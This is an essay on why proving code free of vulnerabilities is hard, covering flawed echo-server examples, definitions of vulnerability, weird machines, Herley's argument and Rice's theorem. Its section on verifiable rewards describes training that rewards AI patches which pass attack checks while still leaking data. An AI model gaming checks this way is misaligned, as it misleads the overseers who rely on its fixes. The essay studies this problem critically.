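# Can anyone verify that code contains no vulnerabilities?

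## Proving a flaw exists and proving none does

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone within the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see, send and control) break one of the program's security requirements, such as that no customer can read another customer's messages. Once someone finds a vulnerability, it is easy to demonstrate. Verifying that a program contains none is a different kind of task, primarily because the two claims differ in their logic, and only secondarily because of anyone's skill or budget.

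A program is a list of instructions for a computer, and its input is whatever reaches it from outside while it runs, such as typed text, a file or a packet from the network. A trace is the record of one execution from first step to last. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and a bug is a mistake in the code that makes the program violate its specification. Many bugs harm nobody, but some are vulnerabilities. An exploit is an input or a tool that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. A patch is a change to the code meant to remove a bug.

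Now take a program P and a rule R that every trace of P ought to obey. Two claims about them are exact opposites:

- Some input makes P break R (∃x: P breaks R on x).
- No input makes P break R (∀x: P obeys R on x).

A single input can prove that P has a flaw. Someone else can run P on that input, called a witness, and see it break the rule, so it does not matter how the first person found it or whether that person is honest. No run can prove that P has no flaw, because that claim covers every input. Even if P behaves well on a million inputs, it could still break the rule on one that nobody has tried.

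In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) estimated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not tell in advance which ones they would ask for.

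Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. People usually quote this as a slogan, but his argument covers only a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, and his remedy was to open the box and reason from its structure. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an exception: where the possible inputs are finite, running every one of them proves correctness. The only obstacle for the multiplier is that its 2^54 possible inputs are too many to run.

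### An echo server with two flaws

A very small program is enough to show how this works out in practice. It is a server that sends back what a client sends to it:

```
receive a packet into in[0..255]; r = number of bytes received
n = in[0]
copy n bytes, starting at in[1], into out[0..63]
send n bytes of out back to the client
```

The server receives every packet into the same 256-byte buffer, `in`, so a new packet overwrites only as many old bytes as it contains. The first byte of the packet, n, is the number of bytes the client wants back. The reply buffer, `out`, holds 64 bytes.

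Suppose a tester sends a packet whose first byte is 100, followed by a hundred letters. The server copies all hundred letters into a space that holds 64 bytes, and the last 36 overwrite whatever is next in memory. If the first byte is 255, the largest value a byte can hold, the server writes 191 bytes past the end of the space. Depending on what is overwritten, the server may crash, continue with corrupted data, or start running the attacker's instructions. This is flaw 1, and the tester's packet proves that it exists.

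The programmer adds a line that rejects any packet with n above 64. This blocks the witness and every other packet of its kind. The reads already stayed in bounds, since even 255 bytes starting at `in[1]` end at `in[255]`. Every access the server makes now lies inside an array that the program allocated.

Then one client sends 65 bytes: the number 64, followed by 64 bytes of private data. A second client sends only one byte, also the number 64. The server puts that byte into `in[0]`, leaves `in[1]` to `in[64]` unchanged, copies those 64 bytes into the reply buffer and sends them. The second client receives the first client's data. This is flaw 2, which was there from the start, and finding and repairing flaw 1 gave the programmer no information about it.

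Fixing flaw 2 doesn't fix flaw 1 either. Checking that the packet contains the bytes its sender asks for, n + 1 ≤ r, closes flaw 2, but the tester's first packet would still pass, because it does contain a hundred letters. Flaw 2 is also easier to miss. A tester who restarts the server before each test could send the same one-byte packet and get back 64 zeros, because no earlier client has left anything in the buffer. The witness to flaw 2 is the two packets sent in order, so for a program that keeps data between inputs, "every input" has to mean every sequence of inputs.

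Suppose the programmer adds both checks. Testing a sample of packets will not prove that the server is now sound, because there are about 2^2048 possible packets of up to 256 bytes. But anyone who reads the code can see that the server only moves the bytes after the first and never acts on their values. Whether a copy stays within the arrays, and within the current packet, therefore depends only on n and r. These have 256 × 257 = 65,792 combinations, which a laptop can run through in a moment, or a reader can check two inequalities even faster. Either method proves the claim for every input, but both rely on the argument from the code that only n and r matter, which no number of successful runs could have supplied.

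A small coding mistake can bring the leak back. In C, a programmer might write the second check as n ≤ r − 1, with r stored as an unsigned number. For an empty packet r is 0, so r − 1 wraps round to an enormous value and the check passes. The empty packet is among the 65,792 combinations, but a person choosing test cases by hand could easily leave it out.

The proof also covers only the two rules that somebody thought to write down. This limitation is central to *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016). A defender wants nothing bad to happen, but no uneventful period can confirm that nothing will. Herley's own six-letter password at a large online retailer had lasted fifteen years without incident, which does not show that it is safe. A defender may replace the vague aim with a list of definite goals and observe whether a system meets them. But an attacker may do something the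 list left out, so a system can meet every goal and still fail. After its first patch, the echo server meets the goal "never touch memory outside an array" but still fails in this way.

Herley's difficulty is therefore separate from Dijkstra's, and harder. Dijkstra's "every input" is a problem of size, which reasoning about a program's structure can sometimes solve. Herley's "every attack" includes attacks that nobody has described, and a formal proof must begin by assuming what an attacker can and cannot do. Herley does not conclude that such proofs are worthless. If an assumed limit on attackers is wrong, a successful attack will expose the error, so the claim can at least be corrected.

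The example for Flaw 2 comes from an argument over Heartbleed, a real vulnerability in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use for encrypted connections. *Attack of the week: OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) traces it to one missing bounds check. In *heartbleed vs malloc.conf*, Unangst reduces it to a few lines much like those above. The server copies as many bytes as the sender's length field specifies, even if the packet is shorter, and so sends out neighbouring memory. Unangst later wrote a version in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents such stray accesses in ordinary code. That version reused a 256-byte buffer, with the length in the first byte, and still leaked earlier data.

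In *Would Rust have prevented Heartbleed?*, Arcieri objected that this flaw was different and milder, because it exposed one buffer while Heartbleed exposed the whole process's memory, including private keys. That seems right, but Arcieri also conceded that Rust programmers do reuse buffers this way for speed. In March 2026, such a leak turned up in lz4_flex, a Rust library for unpacking compressed data. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0041* (2026) records that malformed data could expose the previous contents of a reused output buffer, even with the library's "safe-decode" option on, and rates the severity at 8.2 out of 10.

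Three months earlier, OSV's *CVE-2025-14847* (2025) had given a similar flaw in the MongoDB database a severity score of 8.7. According to MongoDB's *Additional hardening for zlib decompression re CVE-2025-14847*, a function returned the size of the allocated buffer instead of the length of the data in it. As a result, clients could receive leftover data from the rest of the buffer without logging in.

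### Rewards for finding a flaw and for leaving none

The difference between the two claims also determines what an AI system can learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, the score often came from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces the second model with an automatic check, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. A verifiable reward is thus a training score that an automatic check computes without human or model judgement. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a training loop in which the model writes several candidate solutions to a sampled question, the check scores each one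 1 or 0, and an update to the model's parameters makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely and the rest less likely.

"Found a flaw" fits this scheme well because a machine can rerun a witness. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes such a reward in use. The model receives a software project and a description of a known bug, and must build an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source projects, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The check relies on a sanitizer, which is code added to a program to stop it when it commits a given kind of error.

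A crash alone does not count as success, because large C and C++ projects have dozens of crashes that are easy to trigger. The type of error and its location in the code must both match the original report, and the check uses simple string matching to compare them. The team rejected two alternatives. Accepting any input that crashes the old version but not the patched one would reject correct witnesses when the patch is incomplete. Asking a language model to judge gave different results for the same input from run to run.

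The same kind of check would catch flaw 1 of the echo server, because the sanitizer stops the program at the copy. Flaw 2 involves no access outside an array, so it needs its own rule. One client could send a random string, and the reward would be 1 if that string came back to another client. This check takes just as little compute, but someone has to think of the rule first.

When a model is rewarded for leaving no flaw, there is nothing comparable to rerun. One substitute is to run a thousand attacks against the model's patched server and reward the model if they all fail. But if every attack is an overlong packet, the server with only the first patch gets the full reward while it still leaks data, and training then makes such partial fixes more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one failure that remains once a deterministic check does the scoring, a solution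 that passes the check without being correct, and that failure is most of the problem when the claim is that no flaw exists.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. By Wei's criteria, a good check rests on agreement about what counts as a solution, is fast, can be run on many solutions at once, tracks their quality closely and can rank them. Testing code by attacking it is fast and can be done in parallel, but it doesn't track quality closely, because a secure server and a vulnerable one can both withstand every attack tried.

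In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that running the code often gives little or no reliable signal for detecting and repairing vulnerabilities. Systems that detect vulnerabilities learn from human-labelled examples instead.

Saghir (2026), in *The verification asymmetry*, describes the same gap in monitoring a live network. When a defending system reports "all clear", no one can tell at that moment whether the report is correct or the system has missed an intrusion, and the truth may emerge months later. Saghir considers training an attacker and a defender against each other, so that the defender's reports can be checked against the attacker's record. This gives the defender a usable score, but the defender learns only about attacks that its opponent can generate. Showing that the defence is complete would therefore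 require showing that the attacker can generate every possible attack.

However, Saghir goes too far in saying that nobody can check the defender's claim. The two inequalities for the echo server are a checkable argument about every packet, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* already lists proof checking among the domains with automatic verification. A trainer could reward a model for producing a program with a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, but somebody must state the rule and the model must find the proof. Without a proof, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it obeys the rule. People who vouch for a program without such a proof, and sometimes with one, rely on testing, sanitizer runs, static analysis, memory-safe languages and security certificates.

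## What counts as a vulnerability

The echo server's second flaw, which sends one client's old bytes to another, matters only because its clients are strangers. If one engineer ran the server on a private machine and was its only client, the code and its traces would be the same, but the engineer would receive only data they already had. The claim "this program has no vulnerabilities" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone supplies a specification and a threat model.

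### Where the definitions depend on a policy

The main definitions of a vulnerability all refer to a security policy, which states who may do what to which data. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue that gives known vulnerabilities identifiers, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to read, alter or disrupt what they should not). The rules add that a vulnerability allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The international standard *Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC, 2018) also refers to an implicit or explicit policy, as does *Vulnerability* from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws. All three definitions therefore allow the policy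 to be one that nobody wrote down.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007) also refers to "the system's security policy". Its entry, which InterPARES Trust reproduces, includes vulnerabilities in a system's design or specification as well as in its code. A program can therefore meet its specification and still be vulnerable because the specification is wrong.

NIST, the US standards agency, has no single definition of a vulnerability. Its *vulnerability* page collects eighteen entries from its own and other agencies' publications, and some of them conflict even in simple cases. One covers only a *known* weakness, so a program that nobody has examined would have no vulnerabilities. Another covers any software error that causes unintended behaviour, which would include a calculator that rounds wrongly. Several mention a "threat source", and others the system's security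 policy. How much a promise of "no vulnerabilities" covers therefore depends on the definition used.

An older CVE definition depends on a policy without mentioning one. It describes a vulnerability as "a weakness in the computational logic" that has a negative impact when exploited, and an impact is negative only relative to what somebody wanted. Both NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, and Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* reproduce this definition. Under it, the remedy may be to change a specification or withdraw a protocol.

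The terms bug, weakness, vulnerability and exploitable vulnerability are easy to confuse. A bug or a vulnerability is a specific flaw in a particular program. A weakness is a kind of mistake that tends to cause security problems, such as writing past the end of an array. The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public list of these kinds, and the CVE Program recommends using it to classify records. People usually call a vulnerability exploitable when an attacker can use it against a given installation, with its settings and defences.

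The echo server's overlong copy is a bug and an instance of a weakness, but it isn't a vulnerability while the server runs on the engineer's private machine. It becomes one on a public network, because any stranger can send the packet. How much the stranger can do with it depends partly on the protections the compiler and operating system add.

Even the number of vulnerabilities depends partly on convention. If a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow happens first, the CVE Program recommends counting the two as one vulnerability.

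### Who sets the policy

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write log messages. A documented feature replaced certain expressions in a message with values that Log4j looked up, and one kind of lookup could load code from a remote server. Programs often log text that strangers have typed, such as a user name, so a stranger could type one of these expressions and make the program fetch and run the stranger's code. This vulnerability, called Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. Log4j was working as designed, but it let strangers run code on servers, which violated a policy that every operator held and few had written down.

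*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) places Log4Shell among the flaws where someone has to decide what users must always be able to do and what attackers must never be able to do. A tool cannot work this out from the library's code, because the same lookup may be useful in an administrator's configuration file and disastrous in a stranger's message.

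Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, changed what attackers could observe. A modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts running that branch early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work still affects which data is in its fast memory and therefore how long later operations take. An attacker who measures those times can infer data that the program never outputs, even if every line of the program is correct.

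Böhme's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 its developers proved that it enforces an information-flow policy, and Böhme writes that Spectre violated the guarantee of confidentiality. Böhme classes this as an "unknown unknown", a requirement that nobody knew about until an attack exposed it. That seems only half right, because speculative execution was a new source of leaks, but timing leaks were already known and the seL4 proof had left timing outside its model. Spectre did not make the theorem false, but it did change the threat model that a sensible user of the theorem would adopt.

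Under the CVE Program's rules, a program can acquire a vulnerability without any change to its code. The rules allow a new vulnerability to be recognized when faster computers make an old encryption algorithm insecure, or when people become less willing to accept unencrypted protocols.

Suppliers also set part of the policy. Under the same rules, a physical attack on a device should not normally count as a vulnerability, but it should if the supplier claims to defend against it. For example, a phone that erases itself after several wrong passwords has a vulnerability if a thief can bypass the erasure. An insecure default setting should usually count, especially if it would surprise users. It need not count if it is consistently well documented and widely known, so better documentation can remove a vulnerability without a change to the code.

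Microsoft publishes a list of the security boundaries it commits to defending in Windows. The list includes the separation between users but has long excluded the separation between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, because Microsoft treats administrators as trusted. A flaw that lets an administrator into the kernel therefore does not by itself breach a boundary, though an intruder with administrator rights may find it valuable for switching off security software. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation draws a similar line within a programming language's libraries. It places functions marked as internal outside the supported security boundary, so programmers must not call them directly.

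The Linux kernel's developers have taken almost the opposite course since they began assigning their own CVE identifiers in February 2024. They reason in their documentation that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when somebody fixes it, so they assign an identifier to nearly every bug fix they identify. This follows the CVE Program's advice to lean towards assigning an identifier when a case is unclear, though it fits less well with the advice not to count behaviour that has no security impact. Comparing the number of CVEs for Windows and Linux would largely compare two policies for assigning them. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025), Böhme argues that a system with many published CVEs may be more secure than a system with none, because people have looked for flaws in the first.

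### Weird machines

A policy defines which outcomes are forbidden, but not how an attacker can use a mistake in a program to take control of it. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, developed an account of this in the slides *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) and then in the paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

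Dullien starts from the machine the programmer wants. It has a limited set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. An echo server, for example, might wait for a packet, reply and wait again. No such device exists, so the programmer writes software that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. Durusau (2018), in *Weird Machines, exploitability, and proven unexploitability*, paraphrases this as saying that software emulates the machine its author wanted.

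The computer's memory can hold vastly more configurations than the intended machine has states. Some configurations correspond to an intended state, and others occur briefly between intended states. Dullien calls the rest weird states. An overlong copy can put the echo server into a weird state. The server's code then keeps running on data that its author never expected, and each further packet changes that data again. The packets now work as a program, whose instructions are whatever the server's code does to the corrupted memory. This accidental computer is the weird machine. Exploitation means reaching a useful weird state and then programming the weird machine until it breaks a security requirement.

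A commentary in Communications of the ACM describes a shift from seeing exploitability as a programmer's error to seeing it as a property of the target. Attackers reuse mechanisms the target already contains, so blocking known techniques one at a time is not enough.

This account also gives a condition under which a program is provably unexploitable, relative to two statements. The first is a limit on what an attacker can achieve against the *intended* machine. For example, if that machine stores secrets under passwords, an attacker without the password should do no better than guessing. The second describes what power the attacker has over the real computer. The program is unexploitable if no choice of inputs lets such an attacker beat the limit, even from a weird state.

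Dullien applies this to two versions of a small program that stores secrets, and lets the attacker flip any one bit of memory. One version keeps its records in linked lists, where each record holds the address of the next. Changing a bit in an address can make the program treat other data as records, which the attacker can exploit. The other version uses a plain array without such addresses, and Dullien proves that the attacker gains no real advantage. A program can therefore enter a weird state and still be secure.

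The method targets memory corruption and does not cover timing leaks or flaws that are present by design. Log4Shell needs no weird state, because the attacker only uses the intended machine's own functions. Whether the echo server's leak of old data involves a weird state depends on how one describes what the programmer intended. If the intended server keeps nothing from a packet after replying, then leftover bytes that can reach the next client put the real server in a weird state. If the intended server keeps a reusable buffer, the leak is part of its intended behavior, and a proof that the code matches that behavior perfectly would prove that the code leaks.

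### Herley's argument

Even with a definition in hand, a defender may hope to learn from experience which systems are secure. Herley argues in 2016 that experience can teach only half of this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes, with no date after which they stop counting.
2. One bad outcome shows that a system is not secure, but no period without one shows that it is.
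3. "Measure X is necessary for security" means that every secure system has X.
4. Only a secure system without X could refute that claim.
5. By premise 2, nobody can ever observe that a system is secure.
6. Therefore no observation can refute the claim that X is necessary.

The argument appears valid, and its conclusion depends mostly on premise 1. A year without a breach would refute the claim "This server will be breached within a year." But people who want a secure server usually want it to stay secure for longer than that.

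The conclusion does not apply to claims that a measure is *sufficient*. For example, the leak in the Rust library lz4_flex refutes the claim that "programs in memory-safe languages never leak old data." "A program must be in a memory-safe language to be secure" is a claim of necessity. If someone cited a C program that has run for thirty years without trouble, a defender of the claim would answer that nobody has found the flaw yet.

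Formal proof does not remove the asymmetry. A successful attack can show that an assumption about what attackers cannot do is wrong. But a proof that X is necessary assumes that attackers can do something, such as obtain a file of scrambled passwords, and no observation shows that they never will. Defining security by what can happen instead of what will happen does not help either, because nobody can observe that a bad outcome is impossible.

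Herley worries that security advice accumulates in practice, because people add measures in response to new attacks and no evidence leads them to drop any. For instance, using a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. Someone who treated this as necessary for 100 accounts, with 40-bit passwords, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π. About 4,000 of these bits are the passwords, and the rest record which password belongs to which account.

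Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, describe password advice that went uncorrected for decades. From the late 1970s, experts recommended passwords with digits and special characters, assuming users would then choose something close to random. Sites also followed the advice to store passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to check what users chose. When researchers eventually measured the effect of the rules, they found it was not what experts had predicted.

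### Degrees, models and counterexamples

One could reply that security is a matter of degree, so nobody needs to show that a system is perfectly secure. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme proposes measuring security by how much an attack costs. On one phone maker's devices, being able to read and write the kernel's memory was once enough to remove the maker's restrictions, but after years of new defences it is only the first step in a long project. Böhme also suggests that if a company offers a reward for reporting flaws and nobody claims it, attacking the system costs at least as much as the reward.

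Herley anticipated the move to claims of degree, such as "X improves security". Even if users who adopt a measure suffer as many attacks as those who do not, its supporters can still say that it matters only when another defence fails, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. The claim becomes testable only if supporters state in advance when the measure should make an observable difference. Even then, if an attack strikes one user in a million each year, the test may require millions of users and several years.

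Attack prices can at least be observed, which makes Böhme's version better than a vague appeal to improvement. But an unclaimed reward may only mean that no capable person tried, and Böhme concedes that a system can look secure because nobody has an incentive to attack it. A high price is good evidence that flaws are hard to find and use, but it is no reason to think there are none.

In reply to people who want certainty from mathematics, Herley and van Oorschot argue that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks, even if its implementation is flawless. They separate deductive claims, which follow from premises, from inductive claims, which generalise from observations and may always turn out wrong. A proof about a program is deductive and concerns a model. Whether the real computer, its users and its attackers fit that model is an empirical question. Because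 the answer to that question is tentative, any conclusion about the real system is also tentative, however rigorous the proof.

Their example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers attacked a variant of it that had been proved secure. The proof's model ignored differences in how real implementations report errors, and attackers could send small pieces of encrypted text and learn from the responses. The proof was still useful because, as Herley and van Oorschot put it, a formal guarantee concentrates doubt on the assumptions. An analyst can then examine a short list of assumptions instead of everything that might go wrong. The list may contain mistakes, including errors in the formal specification.

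Böhme accepts that formal models differ from real systems but thinks defenders can keep narrowing the gap. Under this proposal, defenders prove that a system has certain properties under certain assumptions, then invite people to attack the real system. When an attack succeeds, they identify the missing property, false assumption or fault in the proof framework. They revise the formal account until the attack counts as a violation, then repair the system, redo the proof and invite more attacks.

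The model for this is the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which counterexamples sharpen theorems and the concepts in them. In 2023, researchers found that pictures cropped with an image editor that Google introduced in 2018 could still contain the part the user had removed, perhaps a credit card number. A specification that described only the visible picture would have allowed this. The kind of revision Böhme has in mind would also require the removed data to be absent from the file. A proof of that requirement would cover every picture, including those that no attacker has tried.

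The arguments show that nobody can finally guarantee that a sufficiently large system has no exploitable flaws. They don't justify Böhme's stronger conclusion that one must assume it has some. That assumption may still be prudent, and ISO/IEC's standard likewise calls it impractical to produce modern software without vulnerabilities. The loop also has no round that is certain to be the last. It stops when nobody can find another attack, and a failed search is the same kind of evidence that Dijkstra and Herley found insufficient. But each completed round produces a proof about all inputs.

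A proof can show that, for every sequence of packets, the echo server returns only bytes from the current packet. The requirement is explicit, and the threat model assumes that attackers can send any packets but cannot alter the server's memory by other means. A critic therefore has to find an error in the proof or identify which assumptions they reject. The claim "The echo server has no vulnerabilities" also covers requirements that nobody has yet written down and attackers with powers that nobody has yet described. No proof can cover those, because a proof needs a fixed statement.

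## Rice's theorem and the limits of automatic checking

Suppose the statement to be proved is that a program never writes outside its arrays, whatever packets arrive. An ideal checker would read the code of any program, always stop, and correctly answer "safe" or "flawed". No such checker can exist, however fast computers become. The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program P ever stops when run on a given input x.

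The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. If such an algorithm H existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

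Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this result to almost every question about what a program computes. Rice wrote about the sets of numbers that programs can list, but textbooks usually state the theorem for functions. Each program P computes a function φ_P, which takes every input to P's output and is undefined wherever P runs forever. Let S be a set of programs that meets two conditions:

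- Membership depends only on the function, so if φ_P = φ_Q, then P and Q are both in S or both outside it.
- S contains some programs but not all of them. (A property that fails this condition is called trivial.)

Then no algorithm decides, for every program, whether it belongs to S.

The proof shows that a procedure for deciding membership in S could also decide whether any program P halts on an input x. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose E is outside S. (If it is inside, the same argument works for the programs outside S.) Choose any program B in S, and let T be a program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then runs B on T's own input. If P halts on x, T computes the same function as B and is in S. If P runs forever, T also runs forever on every input, like E, and is outside S. Therefore, T is in S exactly when P halts on x.

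Rice's theorem applies to the echo server's second flaw, the leak of old data. If we treat the whole list of packets as the input and the whole list of replies as the output, then "each reply repeats bytes of the packet it answers" is a property of the function the program computes. Some programs have this property and others do not, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the property holds.

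### Why overflows need a separate argument

Rice's theorem doesn't cover the overlong copy, because "never writes out of bounds" is a property of a program's execution rather than of the function it computes. Suppose a version of the server writes one stray byte past the end of `out`, into memory that nothing else uses. It sends the same replies as a correct server, so the two programs compute the same function, but only one of them breaks the rule. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, point out that the classical theorem leaves out any event during a run that does not affect the output.

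Some properties of execution are decidable. For example, one can find out whether a program halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. Baldan and colleagues, following earlier work, extend Rice's theorem to many properties of execution, but only under extra conditions. For overflows, it is simpler to reduce the halting problem directly to overflow detection, by turning each program P and input x into a program that overflows exactly if P halts on x.

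The University of Maryland's *Static Analysis Class Exercise* (2020) sketches an obvious way to do this, which is to insert an out-of-bounds access just before every point where P exits. Its solution sheet admits a gap. P may already go out of bounds somewhere else, in which case the answer "flawed" would not show that P halts. The repair is to simulate P instead of running it. From P and x, build this program Q:

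```
ignore the input
simulate P on x, one step at a time, until P halts
a = new array of one byte
a[1] = 0
```

The array has only one element, `a[0]`, so the last line writes out of bounds. The simulator stores P's entire memory as its own data. It adds a new cell whenever P uses an address that doesn't have one, and it checks each of its own array accesses. If P writes past the end of an array, the write changes another simulated cell and Q's real arrays stay intact.

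If P halts on x, Q reaches the last line and overflows, whatever input Q is given. If P never halts on x, Q stays in the simulation forever and never writes out of bounds. So Q has the flaw exactly when P halts on x. A perfect overflow checker would solve the halting problem, because one could write out Q mechanically and give its text to the checker without running it. No program can solve the halting problem, so no perfect overflow checker can exist.

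The same proof works if the last line of Q performs a different forbidden action. The lecture slides in the University of Maryland's *Static Analysis* (2024) list several more undecidable questions, such as whether a program uses memory after freeing it, and attribute them to Rice's theorem. Strictly, using freed memory is also an event during execution, which the theorem doesn't directly cover, but a Q that ends by using freed memory proves that this question is undecidable.

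### Searches that confirm flaws but not their absence

Although no algorithm decides whether a program has an overflow, a simple search finds every overflow that exists. The search lists all possible inputs, shortest first, and at stage k runs the program on the first k inputs for k steps each. The step limit keeps the search from getting stuck on an input that makes the program run forever. An overflow that happens on input number 40 at step 9,000 is found at stage 9,000. If the program has no overflow, the search never ends.

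Computer scientists call such a property semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The absence of overflows is not even semi-decidable. If a procedure could confirm every absence, a tester could alternate its steps with those of the search. One of the two would eventually stop, which would decide whether the program has an overflow, and this is impossible. For the same reason, no algorithm can calculate from a program's code how long the search must run before a tester can safely give up.

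Rice's original proof relied on the same asymmetry. Suppose a procedure reads the numbers a program lists and, after a finite time, confirms that the list has some property. It has read only finitely many numbers, so every list that includes them must also have the property, including the list of all numbers. If a property and its negation were both semi-decidable and each held of some list, the list of all numbers would have both, which is impossible.

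Formal proof has a similar limit. A formal proof system is a precise language with rules of inference, in which a program can check whether a text is a valid proof. The system is sound if it proves only true statements. Suppose a sound system contained a proof of safety for every program that never overflows. Then a procedure could go through all possible texts in order of length and check whether each one proves that a given program is safe. It would eventually confirm the safety of exactly the programs that never overflow, which is impossible. Every sound proof system therefore leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety. This result is closely related to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

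A safe program that cannot be proved safe in one formal system may be provably safe in another. Adding the true statement "this program is safe" as an axiom keeps a sound system sound, but other safe programs will still lack proofs. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) proves the corresponding fact about verifiers, which are tools that receive a program and a claim about it and answer "true" or "don't know". If a sound verifier misses a true claim, adding that claim as a special case improves it. A best possible verifier would therefore have to confirm every true claim, and no sound verifier can do that for claims about overflows.

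Even a short program can be extremely hard to prove safe. For example, a certain inequality about the divisors of whole numbers holds for every whole number if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is true. A short loop could test this inequality for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write outside an array if the inequality ever fails. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether that loop was safe on a computer with unlimited memory. Then an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the hypothesis made with the help of the AI model Claude, as Basu and Sabin reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). That proof also shows that the loop is safe, which could not have been shown by running it for any length of time.

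### What the theorem leaves possible

Undecidability does not imply that secure software is impossible, or that nobody can ever know that a program is secure. The result depends on the existence of safe programs. If every program had an overflow, a checker that always answered "flawed" would always be right, and the question would be decidable. The reduction produces many safe programs, since every Q built from a P that never halts is safe.

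Undecidability also rules out only an algorithm that works for all programs. Rice's paper adds that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions," and the argument that only n and r matter in the echo server is such a method. Developers also choose which program to write, so they can rewrite one they can't prove safe. People who review code from strangers have a harder task, because a stranger can design a program to defeat the checker, but reviewers can still reject anything the checker fails to confirm.

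Refusing in this way means rejecting some safe programs. A useful checker may instead answer "don't know", miss some flaws, or run forever on some programs. The Maryland slides conclude that perfect static analysis (analysis of code without running it) is impossible but useful static analysis is possible. They add that tools usually avoid running forever because this confuses users.

Cuoq (2013), in *Of compiler warnings discussions*, argues for sound analysis from experience with Frama-C, a tool for checking C programs. A sound analyser for out-of-bounds accesses is easy to make, because it can print a warning wherever the program uses a pointer or an array index. Such a tool would be useless, but a better one only has to do well on the programs that people write. On QuickLZ, a compression library, Frama-C's analyser raised a few false alarms and the work uncovered a bug, which has since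 been fixed. On the reference code for Skein, a cryptographic hash function, it raised no false alarms and found no bug. On zlib, another compression library, it raised plenty of false alarms, and the work had uncovered one extremely minor issue when Cuoq wrote the article. These three examples, from someone who works on the tool, show that sound analysis can be useful, but not how often it is.

Another option is to require a proof along with the program. Finding a proof may be arbitrarily hard, but checking one always ends, because a proof is finite and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules.

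Language designers can also restrict which programs people can write. If a language checks every array access as the program runs and stops the program before an out-of-bounds access, no program in that language writes out of bounds. The property is then trivial in the sense of Rice's theorem because every program has it, so there is no need to check each program for it.

Some restrictions on programs, such as a ban on endless loops, are not enough to make safety decidable. Suppose a program reads a number k, simulates P on x for k steps, and writes out of bounds if P has halted by then. This program always stops, but it is safe for every k exactly if P never halts on x, so a checker that could always decide whether such programs are safe would also solve the halting problem. Rice found something similar for lists of numbers, where considering only a class of functions that always produce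 an answer did not help.

### Why analysis is harder than verification

A verifier checks a claim it is given, while an analyser produces its own, such as "n is at most 64 when the copy starts". Cousot and colleagues require both tools to stop on every program. They first prove a version of Rice's theorem for both. If the claims concern input–output behaviour, a sound analyser or a reasonable sound verifier can capture every true claim only when each available claim is true of all programs or of none. They then ask whether either tool can do the other's work.

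An analyser can always serve as a verifier by checking whether the claim it returns about a program implies the claim in question. The paper assumes that an algorithm can compare claims in this way. If there are only finitely many claims, a verifier can also serve as an analyser by trying them all and returning the strongest one it confirms. This works only if the verifier confirms at least one claim about every program. It must also confirm anything weaker than a claim it confirms, and the conjunction of any two claims it confirms if that conjunction is available.

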